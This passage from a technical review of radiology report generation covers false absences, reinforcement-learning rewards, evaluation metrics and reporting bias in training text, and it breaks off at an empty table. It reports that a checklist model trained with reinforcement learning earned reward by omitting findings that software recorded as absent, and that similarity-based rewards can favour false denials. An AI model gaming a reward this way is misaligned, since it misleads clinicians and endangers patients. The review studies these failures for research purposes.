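False absences would be harder to suppress this way. A generator with no earlier image should never write "unchanged", so training can discourage the word for every patient. But "no pneumothorax" is true for most patients, so discouraging it everywhere would remove many correct statements. Other changes to the text address what radiologists leave out. SemEnrich adds sentences describing normal findings, which can make false absences more common, while the PU-DPO method of Kobayashi and colleagues allows for unmentioned findings.

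Another option is to keep the comparisons and give the model what it needs to make them. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a generator that accepts earlier images and clinical context. In *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025), adding context raised the F1 for findings about the pleura, the lining around the lungs, from 41.7 to 52.8. Scores also rose for every other region except the center of the chest, where F1 fell from 37.0 to 33.4.

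### Structured templates

A structured report has a field for each finding or region, so the generator no longer has to guess which ones to mention. Whether this stops it from reporting absences it has not checked depends on what each field contains before the model examines the image.

*Replace and Report*, which Li and colleagues summarize in their study of style, identifies abnormal findings and substitutes them into a normal report template. This improved text overlap compared with generators that write the whole report at once. But if the detector misses a pneumothorax, the sentence "No pneumothorax" stays in the report. The report also states that any other finding the detector misses is absent, including findings it was never trained to recognize.

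Other systems fill the fields by asking questions. *S-RRG-Bench* (2025) describes RadReStruct, which works through a series of questions about the image, and presents a model that predicts the complete report in a structured format. A "no" then at least answers a question about that finding, though the model may still base its answer on how often the finding occurs.

A field could also stay empty until there is evidence for an answer. When Hu and colleagues convert existing reports into structured records, they leave a field blank if the report contains nothing to fill it with. A generator could similarly write "not assessed". That would be less misleading than defaulting to "normal", but a radiologist would have to complete more of the report.

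### Rewards for clinical content

In next-word training, a missed pneumothorax counts only as a few poorly predicted words. Reinforcement learning can instead score the finished report and give clinical errors more weight. Most recent work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several reports for the same image and training makes those with above-average scores more likely.

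The gains so far are often modest. *EditGRPO* (Zhang, Malon and colleagues, 2025) reports an average improvement of 3.4% in clinical measures across four datasets. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found large improvements in report generation, including on a measure that wasn't part of the reward. But its specialized X-ray model trailed other models on the CheXbert score that gives every finding equal weight, which suggests that rare findings may have improved less.

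Rare findings are difficult for GRPO because the model has to write one before training can reward it. Suppose a patient has a pneumothorax and the model mentions it in 2% of its attempts. The chance that all eight reports in a group omit it is $0.98^8$, or 85%, and then no report earns a higher reward for mentioning it. *EditGRPO* addresses this by inserting corrected sentences into the model's reports during training.

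In *Astra* (2026), a study of CT reports, GRPO improved clinical scores on seven datasets, with larger gains on data unlike the training set. The study suggests that reinforcement learning works less well when the training reports have little diagnostic variety, because useful rewards are too rare. *Beyond Language Optimization* (2026) points out that a single reward for a whole report, which covers many findings, gives little information about any one abnormality.

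A poorly chosen reward could even encourage false absences. Gulluk, Van Puyvelde and colleagues (2026), in *SDR*, split the generated and original reports into sentences and reward the model when each sentence has a close match in the other report. For one section of a report, with $n$ generated sentences $g$ and $m$ original sentences $r$, one version of the reward is

$$R = 1-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{g}\min_{r} d(g,r)+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{r}\min_{g} d(g,r)\right), \qquad d(g,r) = \frac{1-\cos(g,r)}{2}$$

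where $\cos(g,r)$ is the similarity that a general-purpose text encoder gives the two sentences. Training with such rewards improved RadGraph-F1 by an average of 7.8% and CheXbert-F1 by 4.5%, in relative terms.

But the reward depends on whether the encoder can tell a finding from its negation. The previous section gave median similarities for a different encoder: 0.84 between "X" and "no X", and 0.55 between two different findings. At those values, if the radiologist wrote "pleural effusion" and the model writes "no pleural effusion", the distance is only 0.08. If the model writes nothing about an effusion, the closest sentence may be about another finding, at a distance of about 0.23. The model would then get a higher reward for denying the effusion than for leaving it out. The similarities could differ for the encoder that Gulluk and colleagues use, so they would be worth measuring before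 training.

They also use these distances to choose among several finished reports, picking the one closest to the training reports. This step doesn't use the image. It improved text similarity for three commercial models, but it could select a typical normal report over a correct description of something unusual.

Rewards can also lead models to treat unmentioned findings as absent. In *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking*, Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to fill in a checklist of 12 findings from an X-ray. A second model, given only the checklist, then judged whether a sentence such as "No pleural effusion" was correct. The first model received a reward if this judgment agreed with the report label.

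When the model left a finding off its checklist during training, the software recorded that finding as absent. The model could therefore earn the same reward for omitting a finding as for checking it and marking it absent. Before training, it listed an average of 10.4 of the 12 findings. After three separate training runs, the averages were 7.6, 10.7 and 11.9.

Training made the checklists more useful. One measure of this is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a checker that ignores the image. On new patients, it rose by 12.6 percentage points under a rule-based check and by 11.8 points with a medical language model that had played no part in the training. Both scores started below 4%.

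But entering missing findings as absent made it harder to tell true denials from false ones. When a finding was missing from the checklist, the language models used as checkers accepted between 1% and 97% of correct denials, depending on the model. After the software entered the missing findings as absent, all but one of the checkers accepted at least 97% of correct denials. They also accepted 90% to 97.5% of denials that contradicted the report label.

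## How evaluation scores treat negated and unmentioned findings

Researchers usually evaluate a report generator by comparing each report it writes with the radiologist's report on the same image, called the reference. Some also use the scores as training rewards. For example, *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) rewards agreement on CheXbert labels and RadGraph terms. If a difference between two reports doesn't change the score, training on that score can't teach a model to write one rather than the other.

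Take the findings section of the invented report as the reference:

> No evidence of pneumonia. Small left pleural effusion. Possible atelectasis at the left lung base. No pneumothorax.

Suppose three generators produce these reports:

- **Template:** "Heart size is normal. No evidence of pneumonia. No pleural effusion. No pneumothorax."
- **Terse report:** "Small left effusion."
- **Altered copy:** the reference with "No pneumothorax" changed to "Large pneumothorax".

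The template is a fixed text that denies the effusion, and the altered copy invents an emergency. The terse report leaves a lot out, but everything in it is true. These are their scores, worked out by hand:

| Score | Template | Terse report | Altered copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| CheXbert-F1, uncertain counted as absent | 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
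| CheXbert-F1, uncertain counted as present | 0 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.86 |

### Word overlap

If the longest sequence of words that two reports share in the same order, allowing gaps, has $L$ words, and the reports have $c$ and $r$ words, the usual F1 version of ROUGE-L is

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{c+r}$$

The template has 13 words and the reference has 17. They share 8 words ("no evidence of pneumonia … pleural effusion … no pneumothorax"), so the template scores 16/30. All three words of the terse report are in the reference, but the report scores only 6/20 because it is short.

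BLEU-2 uses the share of the generated report's single words ($p_1$) and adjacent word pairs ($p_2$) that also occur in the reference, with a penalty for short reports:

$$\text{BLEU-2} = e^{\min(0,\;1-r/c)}\,\sqrt{p_1\,p_2}$$

For the terse report, the penalty alone multiplies the score by 0.009. Researchers normally compute BLEU over a whole test set, where one short report matters less, but a generator that always writes reports this short would still score close to zero.

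In both scores, "no" counts as much as any other word. The altered copy gets 16 of 17 words right, but the wrong word makes it report a large pneumothorax where there is none. A false denial can even raise a score. Adding the sentence "No pleural effusion" to the template raises its ROUGE-L from 0.44 to 0.53, because the words "pleural effusion" are in the reference.

### CheXbert-F1 and RadGraph-F1

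CheXbert-F1 measures the agreement between the two reports' CheXbert labels. Researchers normally compute it for each finding over a test set and then average the scores. The table applies the same idea to the abnormalities in a single report.

Researchers often convert each finding to a yes or no as Jain and colleagues did, counting blanks as absent and uncertain findings as either all absent or all present. The terse report doesn't mention the possible atelectasis, so it scores 1.00 if that finding counts as absent in the reference and 0.67 if it counts as present.

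After this conversion, "No pleural effusion" is scored the same as not mentioning an effusion. The template therefore gets no credit for its correct denials and no extra penalty for its false one. CheXbert-F1 also does not depend on whether an effusion is on the left or the right.

RadGraph-F1 keeps more of this information. *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards* (2022) describes its labels, which mark each term as anatomy or as an observation that is definitely present, uncertain or definitely absent. In the simplest version of the score, two terms match if they have the same text and label. Stricter versions also compare the relations between terms, such as the link from "effusion" to "pleural".

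The reference has ten such terms. The template has seven, and three of them match: "pneumonia" (absent), "pneumothorax" (absent) and "pleural" (anatomy). The template's "effusion" doesn't match because its label is wrong. The false sentence still raises the template's RadGraph-F1 from 0.27 to 0.35, because the match on "pleural" outweighs the mismatch on "effusion". All terms count equally, so the terse report loses as much for omitting "base" as for omitting "pneumothorax".

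| Difference between reports | ROUGE-L | CheXbert-F1 | RadGraph-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding denied or not mentioned | changes the score by a few words | ignored | changes the score by a few terms |
| Finding uncertain or definite | changes the score by a word or two | ignored after conversion | changes a term's label |
| Effusion on the left or the right | changes one word | ignored | changes one term |
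| Present finding falsely denied, or not mentioned | denial can score higher | ignored | denial can score higher |

### Language models as judges

A language model can read both reports and list the errors, with no fixed list of findings. Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, trained a model to do this on 100,000 pairs of reports that GPT-4 had analyzed. It counts six types of error, such as false findings, missing findings and wrong locations, and separates clinically significant errors from minor ones. The score is

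$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{\text{matched findings}}{\text{matched findings} + \text{significant errors}}$$

or zero if nothing matches.

Normal statements can count as matched findings, which helps the template. In one of their examples, two of the three matches are "Costophrenic sinuses are clear" and "No other notable findings". Suppose a judge considers both the effusion and the possible atelectasis significant and ignores missing negatives. The template matches two findings and makes two significant errors, so it scores 0.5. The terse report matches one finding and makes one error, so it also scores 0.5. If the reference and the template both included "No rib fracture", the template would score 0.6 and the terse report would still score 0.5.

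The instructions are also unclear about omissions. They list "missing a finding present in the reference" as an error but tell the judge to evaluate only findings that appear in both reports. The judge has to decide whether a missing "no pneumothorax" counts as an error.

*CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) leaves normal findings out of the score because radiologists differ in which ones they mention. This also avoids rewarding templates. Each abnormal finding gets a weight between 0 and 1 according to its urgency. A report with no abnormal findings scores 1 if the reference is also normal and 0 otherwise. If the effusion has a weight of 0.5 and the possible atelectasis 0.25, the terse report scores 0.67 and the template 0. The altered copy scores −0.2 because a large pneumothorax is urgent and has a weight of 1.

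CRIMSON's developers also built a test of whether a score ranks reports as three radiologists did. Three of its cases concern normal findings. CRIMSON got all three right, CheXbert-F1 got two, and seven other scores, including BLEU, ROUGE-L, RadGraph-F1 and GREEN, got none. But three cases are very few, and the test follows the same principle that the developers built into CRIMSON.

CRIMSON also ignores normal findings that the clinician specifically asked about. If the scan shows no pulmonary embolism, a report can get full marks even if the clinician asked about one and the report doesn't mention it.

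### How RadMatch works

Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *RadMatch*, keep normal findings but give them different weights depending on what the clinician asked. They use a language model in three stages:

1. **Extraction.** The model reads each report separately and splits it into single findings, including normal ones. Each finding gets a status (normal or abnormal) and a level of importance (critical, urgent, notable or routine). Hedged findings such as "possible liver lesion" count as abnormal, and their wording is kept.
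2. **Matching.** The model pairs findings that concern the same thing, even if the reports disagree about it. "Moderate pulmonary edema" and "no pulmonary edema" therefore form a pair with one error, instead of counting as both a missing finding and an invented one.
3. **Grading.** Fixed rules and the model compare each pair on ten attributes, including status, side, severity, certainty and size. Each pair is then correct, partly correct or incorrect. Findings without a partner are either missing or unsupported.

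The main score is the number of significant errors, meaning errors on critical, urgent or notable findings. Leaving out a routine normal statement is not an error, and neither is adding a normal statement that the reference doesn't contain.

The importance of a negative depends on the indication. In the paper's main example, the clinician wants to rule out a pulmonary embolism:

| Reference | Generated report | Result |
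|---|---|---|
| No pulmonary embolism | not mentioned | missing, critical |
| Moderate pulmonary edema | No pulmonary edema | incorrect, urgent |
| not mentioned | Right middle lobe pneumonia | unsupported, urgent |
| Moderate bilateral pleural effusions | Small right and moderate left effusions | no significant error |
| Mild cardiomegaly | Mild cardiomegaly | correct |
| Worsening thoracic spondylosis (wear of the spine) | Stable thoracic spondylosis | routine, not counted |

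This makes three significant errors. If the scan had been for a routine checkup, "no pulmonary embolism" would have been a routine statement, and leaving it out would not have been an error.

Applying the same rules by hand to the invented patient gives each of the three reports one significant error. The template denies a small but notable effusion. The terse report doesn't answer the clinician's question about pneumonia, and adding "No pneumonia" would bring its count to zero. The altered copy reports a critical pneumothorax that doesn't exist. RadMatch records how serious each error is, but its main score counts all three the same.

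### Agreement with radiologists

To validate a score, researchers check whether it ranks reports in the same order as radiologists' error counts do. Kendall's $\tau$ is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Corbière and colleagues compared scores on four sets of reports:

- ReXVal has 50 chest X-ray references, each compared with four reports retrieved from other patients.
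- RadEvalExpert, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) released with *RadEval*, a toolkit for these scores, has 624 reports from three generators.
- RadPref, from the CRIMSON paper, has 100 chest X-ray references with two candidate reports each.
- MetricEval-BodyCT, which Corbière and colleagues built, has 100 CT references. A language model rewrote each one three times and inserted up to seven errors.

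The ReXVal column uses all errors, and the others use significant errors only.

| Score | ReXVal | RadEvalExpert | RadPref | MetricEval-BodyCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| CRIMSON | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| RadMatch | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
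| Radiologists with each other | 0.81 | not given | 0.77 | 0.40 |

The older scores look reasonable on ReXVal but are almost useless on RadEvalExpert, whose reports come from actual generators. Even their ReXVal results are less impressive than they look. Counting the words in the generated report gives a $\tau$ of 0.59 there, higher than ROUGE-L or RadGraph-F1, presumably because longer reports contain more errors. GREEN's low score on CT is consistent with *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026), which warns that developers built these judges for chest X-rays and tested them little on anything else.

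RadMatch has the highest agreement on all four sets, but the same language model does about as well without RadMatch's three stages. When Corbière and colleagues gave the model both reports and asked only for the number of significant errors, its agreement was 0.81 on ReXVal, 0.56 on RadEvalExpert and 0.42 on MetricEval-BodyCT. The advantage of the stages is that a person can check each error.

Three radiologists reviewed RadMatch's decisions for 60 studies, with one radiologist per study. They confirmed 98.5% of the matching decisions and 93.6% of the errors. They disagreed with RadMatch more often about the importance of errors. Of 100 errors that RadMatch had classified as significant, they kept 75, downgraded 21 to insignificant and rejected 4. The radiologists could see RadMatch's decisions before judging them, which probably made them more likely to agree than if they had compared the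 reports on their own.

People also find it hard to judge how important an error is. Every error inserted into MetricEval-BodyCT was meant to be significant, but the radiologists rated only 29% of the errors they found as significant. They also agreed with each other much less about significant errors (0.40) than about all errors (0.69).

### Comparison with a normal template

Corbière and colleagues then used RadMatch to test 13 CT models and 10 chest X-ray models. For each dataset, they also scored a template taken from normal training reports, using the same text for every patient. A radiologist could start from such a template, so a generator should at least make fewer errors than the template.

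The table shows significant errors per report. The last column counts the models that did better than the template by a statistically significant margin.

| Dataset | Template | Empty report | Best model | Models better than template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merlin, abdominal CT | 5.34 | 5.40 | 5.38 | 0 of 10 |
| AMOS-MM, abdominal CT | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.79 | 0 of 10 |
| CT-RATE, chest CT | 2.11 | 2.09 | 1.67 | 2 of 11 |
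| CTRG-Chest, chest CT | 2.39 | 2.39 | 2.63 | 0 of 10 |
| IU-Xray, chest X-ray | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0 of 10 |
| MIMIC-CXR, chest X-ray | 2.53 | 2.86 | 2.08 | 3 of 10 |
| CheXpert Plus, chest X-ray | 2.98 | 3.16 | 2.19 | 3 of 10 |

Of the 41 combinations of CT model and dataset, 38 were significantly worse than the template. X-ray models did better, but only 6 of their 30 results beat the template, and 3 of those come from CheXpert Plus, which has just 62 test studies.

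CT models score worse than the template because they add about as many errors as they remove. On the Merlin dataset, the best model, nnFoundationViT, missed or contradicted 1.27 fewer significant findings per report than the template but made 1.31 unsupported claims. Many such claims seem to reflect what a model usually writes rather than what the scan shows. CT-CHAT reported atelectasis in 57% of the CT-RATE scans where the radiologist reported it and in 49% of the others. A model also named Merlin reported a removed uterus in 86% of the scans whose reference report describes a prostate.

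The result depends on how much an unsupported claim counts compared with a missed finding. RadMatch counts them equally, and 2 of the 41 CT results beat the template. If an unsupported claim counted only a quarter as much as a missed finding, 13 would. A hospital where a radiologist checks every draft might accept that weighting, since deleting a false finding may be easier than noticing a missing one.

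An empty report scores about as well as the template on CT, so the template's normal sentences add almost nothing to its score there. They help much more on IU-Xray, where about half of the significant findings are pertinent negatives. The template gets 43% of the significant findings right without using the image. RadMatch measures whether a negated finding agrees with the reference, but not whether the generator based it on the image.

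ROUGE-L, RadGraph-F1 and GREEN all rank the same template first on CT-RATE, ahead of all 11 models, while CheXbert-F1 ranks it last. A paper that reports only one of these scores could make template collapse look like the best or the worst result.

### Normal and abnormal studies

An average over all patients can hide poor performance on sick ones. *Automated Chest X-ray Report Generation Remains Unsolved* (Zhang, Acosta et al., 2025) compared 24 models on 10,000 chest X-ray studies from 67 US institutions and reported results for normal and abnormal studies separately. The table shows the share of reports without a significant error.

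| Model | Normal studies | Abnormal studies |
|---|---|---|
| MAIRA-2 | 91.95% | 41.98% |
| MoERad-IU | 90.21% | 38.06% |
| MedVersa | 89.01% | 43.32% |

MedVersa's 43.32% is the best result on abnormal studies. Under a stricter criterion, which also rules out less serious errors, it falls to 11.70%.

With these rates, the share of normal patients largely determines a model's average. MAIRA-2 would write reports without a significant error for about 82% of patients if four in five were normal, but only 52% if one in five were. This also makes scores from different datasets hard to compare. GPT-4V, a general-purpose model, had a GREEN score of 0.65 on the mostly normal IU-Xray and 0.16 on MIMIC-CXR.

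A model can look strong on text similarity by doing well on normal patients. MoERad-IU, for example, had the highest BLEU and RadGraph-F1 of all 24 models on normal studies, but on abnormal ones it ranked 13th on FineRadScore, which uses a language model to estimate how serious the necessary corrections are.

### When the reference leaves a finding out

All of these scores treat the radiologist's report as the correct answer. Suppose one generator copies the reference and adds "Mild cardiomegaly", the finding that the invented report leaves out, while another copies it and adds "Heart size is normal":

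| Added sentence | True of the patient? | CheXbert-F1, uncertain counted as absent | Significant errors under RadMatch's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mild cardiomegaly" | yes | 0.67 | 1 |
| "Heart size is normal" | no | 1.00 | 0 |

RadMatch treats a finding as absent if the reference doesn't mention it, and it doesn't penalize additional normal statements. It therefore counts an error when a generated report correctly mentions a finding that the reference omits, but not when the report wrongly says that the finding is absent.

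CRIMSON reduces this problem for some findings. It gives no weight to changes expected at the patient's age, such as a calcified aorta in a 75-year-old, because radiologists vary in whether they mention them. But this wouldn't cover every finding that radiologists skip.

A generator can get a perfect score without interpreting the image perfectly. If it reproduced the radiologists' reports word for word, its CheXbert-F1 would be 1.00. But in *Effect of Radiology Report Labeler Quality on Deep Learning Models* (2021), the labels that CheXbert and the CheXpert labeler extracted from reports reached a weighted F1 of at most 0.55 against image labels.

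Omissions could also have affected the comparison with the template. If an unsupported claim is actually true, the model's error count is one too high and the template's is one too low, because the template missed the finding. On Merlin, nnFoundationViT would match the template if only 1% to 2% of its unsupported claims were true. On CTRG-Chest and AMOS-MM, roughly 20% and 35% of the most favorable model's unsupported claims would have to be true. Omissions could easily explain the result on Merlin, but they would have to be very common to explain the other two.

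Nobody has measured how many of these unsupported claims are true, because the audit compared reports with other reports and not with the images. For one CT-RATE study, NV-Reason-CT described a catheter running from the esophagus into the stomach, and RadMatch counted it as an error because the reference report didn't mention one. But the patient had a breathing tube, and such patients often have a feeding tube too, so the model may well have been right. A radiologist could check by looking at the scan. Doing this for a few hundred unsupported claims would show how much the scores understate what the models detect.

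## Documentation habits in other training text

Like radiologists, people who write photo captions, web pages and hospital notes decide what to write partly by thinking about who will read it. Their text also departs from the facts, though in different ways than radiology reports do.

### Reporting bias

In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) use the term "reporting bias" for the gap between how often people write about something and how often it happens. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" appeared almost four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" appeared 15 times as often as "was on time". A program that collected general facts from text found nearly a million statements implying that people have eyes but fewer than 1,600 implying that they have a spleen.

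Their figures for crashes show how large the gap can be:

| Vehicle | US crashes in 2006 | Mentions of such crashes in the web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Airplane | 83 | 603,933 | about 7,300 |

The web text also covers other years and countries, so the last column is useful only for comparing the rows. Per mile traveled, motorcycles crashed about 650 times as often as planes, but people wrote about plane crashes more than twice as often.

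Gordon and Van Durme give two main reasons why people write about some things more than others. People leave out what their readers already expect, so they rarely write "the man with two legs", and they write more about what they value or find interesting. These habits also vary by genre.

The genre of a text affects what a negated sentence implies about the normal case. "The tree had no branches" suggests that trees usually have branches, since otherwise there would be little reason to mention their absence. Gordon and Van Durme propose using such sentences to learn what is normal. The same inference is wrong in a radiology report, where "No pneumothorax" usually describes the normal case.

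Training on more text doesn't necessarily remove reporting bias. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi found that language models were better at judging common things that people rarely mention, but they also overestimated how likely very rare things were, which amplified the bias already in their training text.

### Separating presence from mention

A model trained on captions learns to predict what people would mention. Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015), in *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, tried to predict what is in the picture as well. They used COCO photographs, which have both captions and separate object labels. The most under-reported object was mentioned in captions only about half as often as it appeared in the photographs.

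Let $z=1$ if an object is present in image $x$, and $y=1$ if the caption mentions it. Their model splits the probability of a mention into

$$P(y{=}1\mid x)=P(y{=}1\mid z{=}1,x)\,P(z{=}1\mid x)+P(y{=}1\mid z{=}0,x)\,P(z{=}0\mid x)$$

One part of the network estimates the probability that an object is present, $P(z{=}1\mid x)$. Another estimates relevance, the probability that a caption mentions the object given whether it is present. Training compares only the combined result with the captions, so it needs no labels for what is in the image.

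The simplest form of positive-unlabeled learning assumes that people mention a fixed share of the objects present, but here that share can depend on the image. People are more likely to mention a fence when it stands between a person and a bear than when it's at a soccer game.

The table shows mean average precision, which averages precision over different cutoffs and then over all concepts. The ordinary classifier learned directly from the captions or tags.

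| Test | Ordinary classifier | Presence output | Mention output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73 objects, checked against the photographs | 63.7 | 66.8 | 66.5 |
| 1,000 words, checked against captions | 34.0 | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| 1,000 tags on Flickr, checked against users' tags | 5.7 | 9.8 | 11.2 |

Only the first row measures whether the model recognizes objects better, since captions and tags have the same omissions as the training text. A classifier trained on the true object labels scored 76.3 on that test, so the presence output closed about a quarter of the gap. The mention output did almost as well, which suggests most of the gain came from training with the split rather than from using the right output afterward.

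The same split applies to an enlarged heart on a chest X-ray. Assume that radiologists never report an enlarged heart when the heart is normal, so the second term is zero. With made-up numbers:

| Image | Presence | Mention if present | Predicted mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obviously enlarged heart | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Mildly enlarged heart | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Normal heart | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

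An ordinary classifier trained on the reports would give the mildly enlarged heart a score of 0.20, which is close to the chance that the radiologist will mention the enlargement but a poor estimate of whether the image shows it.

But the reports only determine the product of the two factors. A score of 0.20 could also mean that the heart has a 20% chance of being enlarged and that radiologists always mention it. Misra and colleagues guided the split by initially assuming that people mention everything present, and by estimating relevance from the whole image. These methods aren't guaranteed to find the right split for X-rays. Having radiologists label some of the images would be more reliable.

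Radiology would also need a larger version of the model. The relevance part would need the indication and the setting, such as intensive care, as inputs, because the image doesn't fully determine either. It would have to predict four statuses instead of two.

### Negation in captions

Image captions rarely mention what is missing from the picture. *Know "No" Better* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) searched LAION-400M, a collection of web images and captions used to train public versions of CLIP, and found a negation in 2.91 million of 414 million captions, or 0.7%. Many of these negations have nothing to do with what the image shows, as in the caption "You will NOT fail with this technique" on a picture of ribs.

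Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, estimated how often a negation describes something a viewer can check in the image. They searched for negation words and then inspected 100 examples from each source, so the last column is approximate.

| Training text | Contains a negation word | Negation matches the image |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B, web captions | 0.8% | 0.1% |
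| COCO, captions by paid annotators | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5, partly written by GPT-4 | 5.2% | 1.4% |
| Molmo, partly from spoken descriptions | 6.0% | 3.2% |

In radiology, by contrast, 98% of the mentions of pneumothorax in the Pittsburgh reports were negated. The images alone don't account for this difference. A photograph of a dog lacks parrots, bicycles and thousands of other things, and its caption normally mentions none of them. A normal chest X-ray also lacks thousands of things, but the radiologist notes the absence of the few that radiologists routinely check for or that the clinician asked about.

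Kamath and colleagues tested how instructions affect the use of negation by having people caption the same 100 COCO photographs under four sets of instructions. With COCO's original instructions, 2 of the 100 captions contained a negation that matched the image. The count was 3 with LLaVA-1.5's instructions, 12 with Molmo's captioning instructions, and 52 with instructions that explicitly asked for negation. An indication has a similar effect on a radiologist, although it concerns a specific finding.

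Larger models and more data of the same kind barely help. Kamath and colleagues tested five sizes of CLIP model on multiple-choice questions about negation, and all five scored between 11.5% and 13.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers attribute this to the missing negations in the training captions, though models trained on radiology reports also show affirmation bias.

### Laboratory tests in hospital records

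Hospital records have the same problem outside free text, since a laboratory result exists only if someone ordered the test. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For each of 272 tests, they checked whether having the test, whatever its result, predicted who would be alive three years later, after adjusting for age, sex and race. It did for 233 tests. Patients who had the test were more likely to die within three years for 211 of these, and less likely for the other 22, which included cholesterol tests and others that doctors order at routine checkups.

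They then compared the test's result with its timing, meaning the hour, the day of the week and the time since the previous test of the same kind. The white blood cell count, which can rise during an infection, shows how timing can matter more:

| When the patient had the test | Result | Alive after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 a.m. | normal | 85.4% |
| 4 p.m. | abnormally low | 93.0% |
| 4 p.m. | abnormally high | 91.4% |
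| Less than a day after the previous test | normal | 78.9% |
| At least a year after the previous test | abnormally low | 97.4% |
| At least a year after the previous test | abnormally high | 95.3% |

Doctors generally order blood tests at 4 a.m. only for patients they are worried about. Whether the patient was in the hospital or visiting a clinic explained some, but not all, of the link between the hour of the test and survival.

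The timing of a test predicted survival better than its result for 118 of the 174 tests where at least one of the two helped. Agniel and colleagues deliberately used very simple models that considered one kind of test at a time. A model that also had a patient's diagnoses and medications would probably gain less from the timing.

Researchers can mistake patterns created by documentation habits for biology. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes a daily rhythm in the blood sugar of critically ill patients that researchers first attributed to the body clock. Later work showed that at least part of the rhythm arose because staff tested sicker patients more often.

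### Negatives that nobody checked

Clinical notes also contain routine negatives, and one study compared them with what the doctors did. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019), observers followed nine emergency medicine residents through 180 patient visits and recorded the conversations. The residents thought the study was about how they spent their time.

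The observers confirmed 53.2% of the body systems that the residents documented examining. The recordings confirmed 38.5% of the systems for which residents documented asking about symptoms. That figure is low partly because residents often wrote that all other systems were negative, which Berdahl and colleagues counted as a claim to have asked about all 14. Without those statements, the figure was 54.2%.

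The unconfirmed examinations were mostly of body parts unrelated to the patient's complaint. Each cell shows how many of the documented examinations the observers could not confirm:

| Reason for the visit | Ears, nose and throat | Heart and lungs | Abdomen, urinary and genital organs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear, nose or throat problem | 0 of 8 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 5 |
| Chest pain or shortness of breath | 22 of 26 | 4 of 38 | 13 of 39 |
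| Abdominal, urinary or genital problem | 27 of 33 | 8 of 45 | 3 of 55 |

The study covered one training program and no radiologists. But if radiologists behave similarly, a pertinent negative is better evidence than a routine negative that the radiologist checked for the finding. Training could then give pertinent negatives more weight, which would require the indication as well as the report.

An unconfirmed statement may still be true, since most people with abdominal pain have normal ears. A model trained on these notes could therefore be right most of the time while learning to describe examinations that never took place. *Beyond human ears* lists invented examinations among the known failures of software that writes notes from a recording of the visit, though it's unclear whether the software learned this from doctors' notes.

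Some copied and templated negatives contradict other evidence. *Charting Practices to Protect Against Malpractice* gives the example of a template that records "no chest pain" for a patient who came in because of chest pain. In *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026) found an intensive care note that read "No new imaging", although the patient had had two X-ray studies in the previous 24 hours. The phrase came from a note written two days earlier.

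In that unit, half of the text in residents' notes from 2017 to 2022 was copied. One reviewer compared the copied text in 173 notes with orders, medication records and radiology reports, and found at least one error in 86% of the notes. Most errors were omissions, such as a current drug missing from the treatment plan. Outdated statements made up 11% of the errors and were more common in notes with more copied text.

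### Why a model may need these habits

Agniel and colleagues object to treating the effects of medical routine as noise. A test order at 4 a.m. reflects the doctor's experience, intuition and examination of the patient, much of which appears nowhere else in the record. Similarly, a radiologist may mention a mildly enlarged heart because it matters for that patient. Removing every trace of such decisions from the training data would also remove this information.

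A model that writes also has to choose what to mention, because a report that listed every absent finding would be accurate but nearly useless. When Misra and colleagues gave a caption generator their mention output instead of the ordinary classifier's predictions, BLEU-4 rose from 27.7 to 29.2. BLEU-4 measures similarity to human captions, so it favors a model of human habits, but readers presumably also prefer captions that leave out the obvious. A radiology system could use the presence output to detect findings, and the mention output together with the indication to decide which to report.

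These habits are informative because a doctor has already made a judgment. When a model predicts a high risk of death because of a 4 a.m. blood test, the prediction partly reflects the concern of the doctor who ordered the test. If software reads an X-ray before any doctor has seen the patient, that judgment isn't available.

### When the habits change

Documentation habits can also differ between hospitals. Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, trained models to predict which intensive care patients would die in the hospital. One version used the latest measurements and their trends over 48 hours. Another also used when and how often staff took the measurements. The table shows how adding the timing and frequency changed the log loss, the same loss used for the image classifiers earlier. Negative numbers are improvements.

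| Trained on | Tested on | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|
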